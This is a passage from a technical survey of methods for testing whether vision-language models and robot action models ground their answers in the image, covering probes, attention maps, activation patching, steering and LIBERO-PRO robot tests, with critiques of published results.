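The lower limit comes from adding noise to the object and counting how often the probe then finds no evidence of it. For LLaVA, the published figures imply that this happened in about 69% of the errors. This calculation assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is absent. If *x* is the share of errors with no evidence, the probe should find nothing in at least 0.69*x* of all errors. Without the noise, it found nothing in 15.6%, so *x* can be at most 0.156/0.69, or about 22.5%, which leaves at least 77.5% with the evidence present.

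The assumption about noise may not hold, because noise hides what an object is as well as its colour. In a real failure, the model may recognise a fire engine but fail to encode its colour, and the image tokens may still favour "red" because fire engines usually are. The probe would then count this prior as visual evidence. It would report evidence more often than it does with noise, so the true share of unused evidence could be below the stated limit. Pictures of objects in unusual colours would test for this.

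For counting, the evidence seems to be missing more often. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used altered pictures from Vo and colleagues, such as an ostrich with three legs. They trained a small nonlinear probe at every layer to read the count from the vector at the end of the prompt. For 49.8% of the answers that followed the prior in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 62.5% in the 7B version, a reliable probe in at least one intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%.

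Even these shares may be too high, since the correct count could pass the threshold at any of several layers. They may also miss cases where the count was readable from the image tokens but not at the end of the prompt. The safest reading is that a probe can usually read colour at the point where the model produces its answer, but often can't read the number of legs there.

The same researchers also tested whether the information the probe can read affects the model's output. They compared normal and altered versions of 197 pictures, measuring how far the change moved the probe's reading towards the new count and how far it moved the model's logits. In layers 12 to 23 of the 3B model, when the probe's reading shifted one standard deviation more, the logits shifted only 0.12 more. In layers 24 to 35, they shifted 0.88 more.

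The strong link in the late layers is partly unavoidable, because the model computes its logits from the last layer. The weak link in the middle layers is more informative. A probe can find "three" there while the model later answers "two", so finding the correct count in a middle layer does little to predict the model's answer. *CueClash* (2026) found a similar gap for depth in Qwen3-VL. A linear probe explained 86% of the variation in depth from the vectors that enter the language model, but the maps the models drew of the scenes lost much of this information.

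### Probing for mirages when an image is present

In these studies, the researchers knew what to look for because they knew which feature had been altered or what the correct answer was. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi and colleagues tried something more ambitious, which was to tell from the activations whether an answer given with an image present was a mirage, meaning that the model would have described the same thing without the image.

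To label examples, they used the proxy mentioned earlier, a comparison of the replies with and without the image:

- If the two replies gave the same answer in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between their word counts), they labelled the reply with the image mirage-like.
- If the reply without the image mentioned that the image was missing or that the question couldn't be answered without it, they labelled the reply with the image non-mirage-like.
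- If the model invented a description without the image but gave a different answer or wording with it, they called the case ambiguous and left it out.

A probe trained on these labels might learn to recognise the topic of the question instead of the mirage. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write four paraphrases of each question. When one version led to a mirage-like reply and another did not, they paired the two, which had the same image and nearly the same wording.

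They then trained four types of probe. The first was the linear probe described above, logistic regression on the activations from one layer. The second was a two-layer neural network, which can detect nonlinear patterns. The third was logistic regression on the joined activations from all layers. The fourth, the difference probe, used the activations for a question with the image minus those for the same question without it.

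The table gives their accuracy on the residual stream after training on the paraphrase pairs. The test sets contained equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score about 50%. The last row shows the accuracy of a simple classifier that used only the words of the replies.

| Method | Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | Ovis2.5-2B, three benchmarks | Qwen3 32B, VQA-RAD | Qwen3 32B, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
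| Logistic regression, one layer | 75.0% | 72.2% | 72.0% | 61.2% |
| Two-layer network | 72.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 67.0% | 64.0% | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Difference probe | 97.4% | 91.8% | 96.0% | 77.4% |
| Words of the reply only | 61.9% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 52.2% |

The activations therefore carry some information about the label that the words of the reply don't, though the advantage is modest. Ben-Levi and colleagues state that logistic regression beat the word-based classifier in every comparison, but in their own results for MedXpertQA, a probe on one set of Ovis activations scored 63.3%, against 66.7% for the word-based classifier. That dataset had only 18 paired examples, too few for either figure to be reliable.

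The labels are a more serious problem. If a model uses an X-ray to report clear lungs but would have reported the same thing without it, its answer is labeled mirage-like. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can detect that an X-ray is missing yet ignore one that is provided. A probe trained on these labels therefore learns to predict whether the model would invent an answer without an image, not whether it used the image it had.

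The results of 96% and 97% are less impressive than they look. A difference probe compares activations from runs with and without the image, and the label comes from comparing the replies in the same two runs. The activations cover the replies as well as the questions. If the run without the image includes its own reply, as seems likely, the probe gets the difference between a description and either a matching description or a statement that no image arrived. These two cases are easy to tell apart, and anyone with both replies can do it by reading them.

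When a system is in use, each answer comes with only one set of activations, so the relevant results are the 72% and 75% for logistic regression. If 100 of 1,000 answers were mirages, and a probe correctly classified 75% of the mirages and 75% of the other answers, it would flag 75 mirages and 225 other answers, so three out of four warnings would be false.

### Textual bias and spurious images

The probes worked better on VQA-RAD than on the other benchmarks, which Ben-Levi and colleagues cite as support for dividing mirages into textual biases and spurious images. A spurious image would be a set of activations like those a real picture produces. The researchers suggest that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images, and that the other benchmarks mix the two kinds, which makes a single probe less accurate.

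To measure how much the text helps, they introduce the Prior Harnessing Index:

$$\mathrm{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^{*}\mid Q) - \log p(a^{*}\mid Q_{\emptyset})$$

Here *a*\* is the correct answer, *Q* is the question without its image, and *Q*∅ is the empty prompt "What is the answer?". If the question raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.3, the index is ln 3, or about 1.1. For Ovis, the average index was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. On VQA-RAD, questions with a lower index were more likely to produce mirage-like replies (a correlation of −0.36). The researchers infer that the text doesn't explain these mirages and that the model must be using false visual content.

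The inference fails because the index tracks only the probability of the correct answer, and a mirage can be a wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", but the wording pushes a model towards "no". The probability of "yes" might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, giving an index of about −1.6. The model would answer "no" with or without the film, purely because of the text. So a model with a very low index can still have a very strong textual bias.

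The index also isn't comparable across benchmarks. MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA list their answer options in the question, but the empty prompt doesn't. Listing an option may raise its probability even if the model can't identify the right one. Subtracting the average rise for the wrong options would correct for this.

Other evidence for the split is no stronger. GPT-5-mini judged that a person would need the image to answer 98% of the mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But it judged the same of 99% of the non-mirage-like cases on VQA-RAD. Nearly all questions in that benchmark need the image, so the 98% figure doesn't distinguish mirage-like cases from the others.

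One experiment counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis. If questions that need an image and questions that don't led to different kinds of mirage, separate probes for each type should do better, and a probe trained on one type should do worse on the other. Ben-Levi and colleagues trained such probes on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. Accuracy was between 58% and 61% in every combination, and the probe trained on questions that didn't need an image did slightly better on those that did. They respond that people and models may need images for different questions. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hypothesis without a successful prediction.

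The two kinds of mirage may still exist. A more direct test would be to train a probe on real X-rays to detect a detail the question doesn't mention, such as a pacemaker, and then apply it to runs with no X-ray. If the probe detected a pacemaker before the model wrote about one, this would suggest that the model had formed something like an image. The probe would need to use activations from text positions, because a run without an X-ray has no image tokens.

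### Attention weights as evidence

Many tools display attention as a heat map over the picture. At each position in the sequence, every attention head assigns weights that add up to one across the positions it can draw on. The map shows the weights on image tokens, with brighter areas for higher weights. A bright area over a banana does not prove that the model's answer came from the banana.

Attention was the best method that Veikherman and colleagues tested for locating an object, with an AUC of 1.00 on LLaVA and 0.96 on Qwen. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) cites work by Kang and colleagues in which a few attention heads located objects well without training for the task.

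Attention also affects answers. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention to the relevant object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors where their probe had found evidence and 12% of the other errors. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. These drops would be more convincing if compared with the drops from masking the same number of other patches, since covering almost a third of any image may lower accuracy.

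But an attention weight shows only how strongly a head draws on a patch, not what information it takes. A head can draw on the blue banana and pass on that it is a banana but not that it is blue. This fits the results of Veikherman and colleagues, whose attention-based method was much worse at identifying attributes than at locating objects. On LLaVA, its AUC was 0.83 for colour and 0.69 for shape, compared with 0.97 and 0.91 for their probe based on word rankings.

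Some bright areas in an attention heat map have nothing to do with the question. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) describes a small set of image tokens that act as attention sinks, receiving a lot of attention but carrying little information about the picture. Their vectors are nearly identical from one image to the next, so the map may show similar bright spots for a banana and a chest X-ray. Comparing the map with maps for unrelated pictures can reveal these sinks.

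The appearance of an attention map is also a poor predictor of whether an answer is right. Across 3,090 examples, Mann and colleagues found that correctness had almost no correlation with how widely attention was spread (−0.012) or with the number of separate bright areas (0.001). A classifier using attention from all 32 layers of one model did better, with an AUC of 0.725, but a linear probe on the activations at a single layer reached 0.956.

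The probe predicts whether a model's answer about an object's presence in the picture is correct, so that last figure doesn't show that it detects grounded answers. A model might say "yes" to a chair in a dining room because dining rooms usually have chairs. If there is a chair, the answer is correct, and a good predictor of correctness should give it a high score.

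## Intervening on internal activations to test what causes the answer

A probe can read "blue" from the activations of a model that answers "yellow", so finding a colour there doesn't show that the answer depends on it. To test this, researchers change the activations during a run and check whether the answer changes. The main method is activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

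### Activation patching step by step

Suppose we have two photographs of the same banana, one yellow and one recoloured blue, and the question "What color is this banana?"

1. Run the model on the yellow banana and save the vectors it computes. This is the donor run.
2. Run the model on the blue banana with the same question. This is the receiving run, and here the model answers "blue".
3. Repeat the receiving run, but at one layer overwrite the vectors at certain positions with the donor's vectors from the same layer and positions. These may be the positions of the image tokens, the words of the question, or only the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.
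4. Let the remaining layers finish, then record whether the answer is now "yellow", still "blue" or something else.

If the answer flips to "yellow", the copied vectors carried information about the colour that the later layers use.

A count of flips misses partial effects. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, therefore use a restoration score, which for the banana is

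$$\text{restoration} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\text{yellow}) - P_{\text{receiving}}(\text{yellow})}{P_{\text{donor}}(\text{yellow}) - P_{\text{receiving}}(\text{yellow})}$$

If the probability of "yellow" is 0.05 in the receiving run, 0.95 in the donor run and 0.50 after patching, the score is 0.5. The patch has moved the probability halfway to its value in the donor run, although "blue" may still rank first.

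### Copying evidence in and taking it out

The banana patch removes evidence of blue and adds evidence of yellow at the same time, but other designs do only one of these. Researchers can add evidence alone by starting from a run with no usable picture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time to its clean value. Suppose the "blue" logit is 4 points above the "yellow" logit with the clean picture, 1 point below it with noise, and 2 points above it after one component is restored. That component has recovered 3 of the 5 lost points, so it can carry evidence about the colour, though the model may not need it.

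Researchers take evidence out by blocking or zeroing a component in a normal run. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that component, but it may still have been using it. For example, Salazar and colleagues found that when Qwen3-VL-4B named an object in a natural photograph, the last position read the object's identity directly from the image tokens. Yet blocking this direct route raised accuracy by 1.4 points. The model could fall back on a second route, in which the words of the question pick up visual information and the last position reads it from them.

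A tester who blocked only the direct route would have concluded that this route didn't matter. Likewise, an answer that stays the same after a visual pathway is blocked may still be grounded, because the evidence may have arrived by another pathway.

### Replacing every position at one layer

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran the banana experiment on nine of their ten models, using 100 recoloured objects for each. The donor activations always came from the run on the standard picture. They chose which layer to patch in each model based on its crossover, where the image's answer overtakes the prior's. In their worked examples, they patched layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 19 of 32 in InternVL2 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL, each slightly before the model's average crossover.

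Copying the vectors at every position flipped 60 to 84% of answers from the altered colour to the usual one, depending on the model, while copying only the vector at the last position flipped 0 to 1%. The paper presents the first result as proof that the chosen layer causally affects whether the answer follows the image.

But the first result is close to guaranteed by the design. In these models, the layers after layer *ℓ* compute the logits for the next word entirely from the vectors at that layer:

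$$\text{logits} = F_{\ell}\big(h^{\ell}_{1}, h^{\ell}_{2}, \dots, h^{\ell}_{n}\big)$$

If all *n* vectors come from the donor run, the later layers repeat the donor run and produce its logits. The model then answers as it did for the yellow banana, as if the tester had swapped the photographs. This would happen at any layer, so the flips don't show that the chosen layer is special.

The published procedure fits this description, since the researchers inject the donor's vectors at all positions of a single layer. The guarantee covers only the first word of the answer, because the layers before the patch still hold vectors from the blue banana, and the model can use those when it computes later words. The guarantee would also fail for Llama-3.2-Vision, whose later layers can read the image again through separate connections.

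The rate stays below 100% because some runs don't start or end with the expected colour. For example, the model may already have called the blue banana yellow, or it may have called the yellow one gold. Among examples where the model first gave the altered colour, the patch flipped 79 to 94% of the answers. LLaVA-Next's flip rate was 82%, close to the 82.1% accuracy that Golovanevsky and colleagues had found for it on the standard pictures. The flip rates for Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek's Janus model were seven to eight points above their accuracies in that earlier study, possibly because the examples and scoring differed.

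Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the layer's influence runs in one direction, because none of the 900 patches flipped an answer from the usual colour to the altered one. But every donor image showed an object in its usual colour, so a flip to the altered colour would have required the model to call a yellow banana blue. Using the blue banana as the donor would probably have reversed the flips.

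A donor with a third colour would be more informative. "Yellow" is both the colour in the donor's photograph and the answer the prior favours, so a flip to "yellow" can't show which produced the answer. If the donor's photograph showed a purple banana, a flip to "purple" could only have come from the copied visual evidence.

### Image tokens and text tokens

Copying only some positions is a real test because the rest of the receiving run is left in place and can counteract the change. The table shows how many of the 100 answers changed to the usual colour.

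| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| LLaVA-Next | 60 | 58 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2 8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| InternVL2 26B | 72 | 72 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

In seven of the nine models, changing the image tokens had almost the same effect as changing everything. At the chosen layer, the colour that would determine the answer was still in the image tokens, and the later layers read it from there. This is good evidence that these answers depended on the picture.

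Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' own results for Qwen2-VL 7B count against their stronger conclusion that the text tokens provide no causal information. Copying all positions flipped 82 answers, copying only the image tokens flipped 57, and copying only the text tokens flipped none. About 25 flips therefore needed both image and text tokens. In those examples, the text positions already held enough evidence of the altered colour to preserve the answer after the image tokens had changed.

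The researchers attribute the difference between models to architecture and size, because all three larger models kept the full effect with image tokens alone. The depth at which they patched each model may explain the difference instead. Qwen2-VL 7B and InternVL2 8B had the latest crossovers, so they were patched in later layers, where some of the colour information may already have left the image tokens. The larger versions crossed over earlier. Patching each model at several depths would show whether size matters.

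Whether the answer depends more on the image tokens or the question's words also varies with the question. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures with the same question, and replaced the vectors of the question's words at every layer with those from the other picture. The image tokens and the question's words then carried evidence for different answers. On natural photographs, only 3.3% of answers matched the picture that the words' vectors came from when the model named an object, but 91.4% did when it judged where one object was relative to another. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also made object naming depend more on the words' vectors. The near-zero values in the text column of the table above may therefore be specific to short questions about colour.

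Text tokens can also carry visual information when that column shows a zero. Salazar and colleagues gave the model a picture of pure noise and copied in the vectors of the question's words from a run with the real photograph. The model then named the object correctly 81.9% of the time, compared with 9.6% when it received no image. The words' vectors had carried the object's identity, but intact image tokens had outweighed them.

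The result also depends on which image tokens a researcher copies. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on images of coloured squares arranged from left to right. Copying only the tokens that covered the squares didn't reliably change answers about their order, but also copying the tokens for the strips of background around them did. A patch limited to the banana could therefore miss information the encoder has spread to other parts of the image.

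Image tokens seem to change little as they pass through some models. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied image vectors from early layers of Qwen2-VL into its final layers and found the output almost unchanged (a mean shift of 0.009, against 11.36 for text vectors). This suggests that the model finishes processing image tokens early. But the last position may have already taken the information it needed from the image before those final layers, in which case even another picture's vectors would have made no difference. The paper's result for PaliGemma2-10B is stronger evidence, because the transplanted image vectors raised the logit measure from 12.85 to 16.44, so later layers must still have been using them.

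### Why patching the last position sometimes works

Patching the last position, a standard method for text-only models, must work in VLMs at some depth, although Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude from their 0 to 1% result that it fails. The model computes its logits from the last position after the last layer, so copying the donor's vector there always transfers the donor's answer. Copying it before the first layer does nothing, because both prompts end with the same token. The effect has to rise from zero to 100% somewhere between those two points.

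Two other studies looked for this transition and found it.

| Study | Difference between the two runs | What they copied at the last position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | The picture | The whole vector at one layer | 0 to 1% of answers flipped |
| Lietzow and colleagues | The question | The whole vector, at each layer in turn | The effect builds up in the second half of the model |
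| Li and colleagues | The instruction | Attention outputs over a band of layers | The answer shifts at mid-to-upper layers |

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used the same recoloured objects. They asked two questions about one picture, "What color is this strawberry here?" and "What color is a strawberry usually?", and copied the last position's vector between the runs. Most of the effect appeared within a window of 7 to 16 layers that began 52 to 76% of the way through the model. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' worked examples use layers 38 to 64% of the way through, before or near the start of such a window. After a patch that early, the later layers can still read blue from the receiving run's image tokens and write it back into the last position.

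In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li and colleagues copied a different component, the attention heads' output at the last position, across several neighbouring layers. Because the donor's outputs replace those of the receiving run, the heads in that band can't restore the receiving run's information. The widest band the researchers found covered 12 layers, from layer 10 to layer 21 of Qwen3.5-4B.

Depth and component may therefore account for much of the disagreement, but the experiments also changed different things between runs. Li and colleagues kept the picture and question the same and changed only the instruction to use or ignore the image. The image tokens come before the instruction, and each position draws only on earlier ones, so their vectors are identical in both runs and copying them would change nothing. This experiment shows where the instruction takes effect, whereas the blue-and-yellow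 pair shows where the model carries the colour. Li and colleagues also had to fine-tune their models first, because the originals obeyed both instructions on too few examples, and this training may have affected where the transition occurs.

Salazar and colleagues link the two designs. They changed the picture and kept the question, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did, but patched each layer separately. In object naming, the object's identity reached the last position from the image tokens only in later layers. This supports depth as the main explanation, though the decisive test would copy the last position at every layer of the original nine models.

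After patching identified a small group of attention heads, 2.5 to 4.8% of the total, Lietzow and colleagues also set the outputs of the most influential ones to zero at the last position. When the question asked for the usual colour, this flipped 68 to 96% of answers to the colour in the picture, but it flipped only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers when the question asked about the picture. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need extra computation to answer from prior knowledge.

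But "red" is the correct answer to the question about a usual strawberry, so the heads may respond only to the word "usually". When the researchers selected heads by varying the picture instead of the question, removing them flipped up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. That is still below the 68 to 96% range, but the difference between the two kinds of answer is much smaller. Neither experiment explains why a model asked about this particular blue banana wrongly answers "yellow".

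### Steering towards the visual evidence

If a model has encoded blue but answers "yellow", strengthening its internal evidence for blue might correct the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this in three models, using two methods. In the first, simpler method, they averaged a layer's vectors over recoloured pictures, subtracted the average for standard pictures, and added a multiple of the difference at every position. In the second, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a vector into many separate features. They strengthened the 50 features most associated with the recoloured pictures and weakened the 50 most associated with the standard ones.

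The table shows accuracy on 293 recoloured objects, with the number of answers each method corrected and spoiled.

| Model | Before | Added direction | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86.0% | 87.4% (6 corrected, 2 spoiled) | 88.1% (6 corrected, 0 spoiled) |
| InternVL2 | 83.6% | 87.0% (16 corrected, 6 spoiled) | 87.4% (14 corrected, 3 spoiled) |
| Qwen2-VL | 88.4% | 91.8% (11 corrected, 1 spoiled) | 90.4% (8 corrected, 2 spoiled) |

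The largest gain is 3.8 points, or 11 more correct answers, because the intervention corrected 14 answers and spoiled 3. If it were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 80. However, the researchers tried five layers and several strengths for each model, and the table gives the result for the best layer. They don't describe using separate examples to choose it. If they chose it using the same 293 examples, some of the gain is probably luck.

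It is also unclear what the intervention strengthened. The added direction is the average difference in activations between objects in unusual colours and objects in usual ones, so it may represent something like "not the expected colour" instead of "blue". Adding it could then make the model misreport the colour of an ordinary yellow banana. Accuracy on the standard pictures would show whether this happens, but the published results cover only the recoloured ones.

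Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, adding the direction at layer 3 gained 3.4 points, while adding it at layer 19 gained none. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that steering has to happen before the model resolves the conflict between image and prior. Most errors still remained. InternVL2 got about 48 of the 293 wrong before steering, and its best result corrected 14 of them.

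Li and colleagues got a larger effect by learning a direction from examples instead of averaging. At one layer, they set the last position's component along this direction to one value for "follow the image" and another for "follow the prior". With no written instruction, the original models preferred the right answer under both settings on 37.7% of examples, compared with 14.7% when they had written instructions. A random direction gave 5.9%, so the gain depended on the particular direction.

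This is mainly a way to switch models between two sources. In the setting that favours the image, the models preferred the image's answer 54.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% with a written instruction. The experiment also shows that steering can work at the last position alone, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found no effect with their averaged direction.

### Patching models that accept false statements

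The same methods apply when the misleading expectation comes from the user. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, gave models a picture and an obviously false statement about it, such as that a couch was above a teddy bear, and asked whether the statement was true. LLaVA-1.5 accepted 78% of such statements. Thube then copied activations from runs in which the model correctly rejected a statement into runs on the same picture in which it wrongly accepted one. Across 420 trials at various layers and components, this changed the answer from "TRUE" to "FALSE" about 23% of the time.

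This shows that changing internal activations can sometimes reverse the error, but not that the patch restored visual evidence. Every donor run ended in "FALSE", so the patch may have copied a decision to reject the statement. Patching the same activations into runs with true statements would distinguish between these explanations. If correct "TRUE" answers also changed to "FALSE", the patch would only be transferring an answer.

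The location of the effect is uncertain too. Thube attributes it to the model's middle and later cross-attention layers, but LLaVA has no separate cross-attention layers because it places image tokens in the same sequence as the words. The most effective layers were 7 and 8, which would be early in a 32-layer model.

Thube also patched CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Copying activations near the output raised the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the correct caption's by about 0.05 to 0.07 on average. Activations from matched donors had a larger effect than those from random donors, so their content mattered. But some movement towards the donor is expected when the copied activations are close to the final output.

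### Controls for an intervention

Patching and steering can change an answer just by disturbing the model, and they can leave it unchanged for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A convincing experiment needs several controls:

- Copy a run's own activations back into it. The answer must stay the same, and if it changes, the software has a fault.
- Repeat the patch with random donors, such as runs on unrelated pictures. If they turn "blue" into "yellow" as often as the yellow banana does, the flips aren't due to evidence of yellow.
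- When removing tokens, also remove an equal number of irrelevant ones. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) draws these at random from parts of the picture that support neither answer, and averages over several draws.
- Match the prompts. If the wording differs between the runs, the patch may transfer an instruction instead of a colour, and the positions may no longer line up.
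- Ask unrelated questions during the same intervention. After a patch that should affect only colour, the model should still recognise a banana and count the objects on the table.
- Include items where image and prior agree. An intervention that strengthens visual evidence should leave "yellow" in place for a yellow banana.
- When a patch has no effect, show that a different patch at the same layer and positions can have one. Otherwise, the model may have stopped reading those positions before the patch.

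As with probing, outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models, so they have to rely on tests that withhold or change the input.

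## Testing whether a robot acts on the scene in front of it

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces movements, so a tester can rearrange the objects on a table and watch where the robot's arm goes. This requires access to the robot but not to the model's internals. The tests below suit models that receive camera images directly, not planners that receive a written description of the scene.

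### Why success on a familiar layout shows little

Researchers often train and test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the tests reuse the instructions, objects and backgrounds from training, and shift the objects' starting positions too little for a viewer to notice.

Suppose the soup was on the left in every demonstration and is there again in the test. The robot could pick it up by finding it with its camera or by repeating a memorised movement to the left, so a success rate of 97% doesn't show which method it used.

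Training doesn't encourage the robot to use its camera either. If the soup's position barely varies in the training data, the image adds little to what the robot can learn from the instruction about where to reach, just as a photograph of a banana adds little to what we already know about its colour.

### Five changes to the scene and the instruction

The tester starts with a task the robot performs reliably, such as "Put the soup in the basket", then changes one thing at a time.

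| Change | Robot that uses the present scene and instruction | Robot that repeats a memorised movement |
|---|---|---|
| Move the soup | Closes its gripper on the soup | Closes its gripper where the soup used to stand |
| Remove the soup | Grasps nothing | Grasps the air where the soup used to stand |
| Put milk in the soup's place | Leaves the milk alone | Picks up the milk |
| Ask for the butter instead | Closes its gripper on the butter | Goes to the soup, or to where the butter stood in training |
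| Replace the instruction with random letters | Doesn't start a task | Picks up the soup |

Moving the soup is the most informative test because the robot can still reach it, but not by repeating the memorised movement. When the soup is missing, the correct response is to do nothing. Demonstrations rarely show this, so a robot may detect that the soup is gone and grasp anyway. Replacing the instruction with random letters tests only whether the robot uses the instruction. A robot that picks up the soup after receiving "xxx" may still have used its camera to find it.

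Failure to pick up the moved soup doesn't prove that the robot memorised a movement, because some models fail after almost any change. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) kept the target and the instruction the same and placed one irrelevant object at different points on the table. The five VLAs they tested failed in 15 to 58% of runs, and the failures clustered around particular positions of that object. A tester should therefore also move something irrelevant, and record where the arm goes as well as whether the robot succeeds.

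### Recording where the gripper first closes

A robot fails the task if it finds the moved soup but drops it, or if it grasps at the soup's old position. To distinguish these failures, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, record which object is nearest the gripper when it first receives a command to close. If that is the requested object, they call the close a reach.

A success rate alone doesn't show how often a robot reaches the target, and the two rates can differ widely. When the researchers moved LIBERO objects by less than 20 cm, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, reached the target in all 40 runs but completed the task in only 47.5%. With targets 20 to 30 cm away, it succeeded slightly more often (57.5%) than it reached (55.0%), because an arm can close in the wrong place first and then recover.

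A robot can also reach an object by coincidence. If the tester moves the soup to where the butter stood in training, a memorised movement towards that spot will end at the soup. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a stricter count that excludes such cases.

### Success rates before and after the changes

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO by changing the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings in the LIBERO benchmark. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original benchmark fell as low as 0.0%. When the researchers moved objects in the Goal group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none. OpenVLA and π0 always failed once an object was more than 0.2 units (probably metres) from its usual position, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about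 0.4.

The paper's most striking examples come from a task in which a robot arm puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still went to where the bottle usually stood and grasped the air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement towards the salad dressing.

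The paper gives no counts for these examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Not all of them support its conclusion that the models recall movements instead of perceiving the scene. The grasp at empty air fits that conclusion well, but a robot that picks up soup instead of salad dressing may have used the camera to find the object, even though it failed to check what the object was.

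Zhang and colleagues later ran six VLAs on LIBERO-PRO's position changes, with 500 runs in each group of tasks. The table gives the models' success on the original benchmark, then reaches and successes for each group. The original scores come from the models' developers, except for π0.5's.

| Measure | OpenVLA-OFT | SmolVLA | TurboVLA | π0-FAST | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the original benchmark | 96.8% | 87.3% | 97.7% | 85.5% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
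| Object tasks, reaches | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| Object tasks, successes | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 16.6% |
| Goal tasks, reaches | 29.6% | 24.8% | 31.6% | 48.6% | 22.8% | 75.8% |
| Goal tasks, successes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 14.0% | 33.2% |
| Spatial tasks, reaches | 85.4% | 88.8% | 71.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Spatial tasks, successes | 27.6% | 0.0% | 16.2% | 29.0% | 8.4% | 45.2% |

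TurboVLA had the highest score on the original benchmark but almost never reached a moved object in the Object tasks. Testing only one kind of change can hide this failure. Models that reached almost nothing in the Object tasks reached the target in 71 to 90% of Spatial runs, perhaps because a memorised movement still ended close enough to it. A tester who used only the Spatial tasks would have missed most of the problem.

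### Asking a physical robot for an absent object

Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, tested whether a physical UR10e arm would pick up the wrong object when the requested one was absent. They put one object on the table, such as ketchup, and asked for either that object or a different one, such as mustard. They tested every pairing of four objects 20 times. When the requested object was absent, the models π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 picked up the object on the table anyway, often in more than 75% of runs.

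In a larger comparison with 100 runs per model, π0.5 left the wrong object alone at most about 40% of the time, and the other standard VLAs did so 10 to 15% of the time. When the requested object was present, the models succeeded at least 80% of the time if it was the only object on the table, but their success fell below 10% as the researchers added distractors.

The training demonstrations probably explain much of this. Each of the 2,000 demonstrations showed a single object, and the instruction always named it. A model could therefore imitate every demonstration without using the instruction, by picking up whatever was there. The result shows that the models ignored the name, but they may well have used the camera to locate the ketchup. Ignoring the name is a different fault from returning to a memorised place, and more varied demonstrations might fix it.

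Vo and colleagues used a separate vision-language model instead. It finds the regions that match the instruction and masks the other objects, and a further step converts what remains into depth images for the VLA. With this addition, the robot rejected about 95% of requests for absent objects and still succeeded about 80% of the time among seven distractors. The added model checks whether the object is present, so the VLA itself may be no better at recognizing when an object is absent.

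They also changed the background while leaving a single correct object on the table. Scattering coloured paper around the object typically lowered the standard VLAs' success rates by 10 to 15 percentage points, and π0.5's fell to nearly zero. Irrelevant changes can therefore make a physical robot fail too, so physical tests need the control with an irrelevant object as much as simulated ones do.

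### Scene shortcuts and instruction shortcuts

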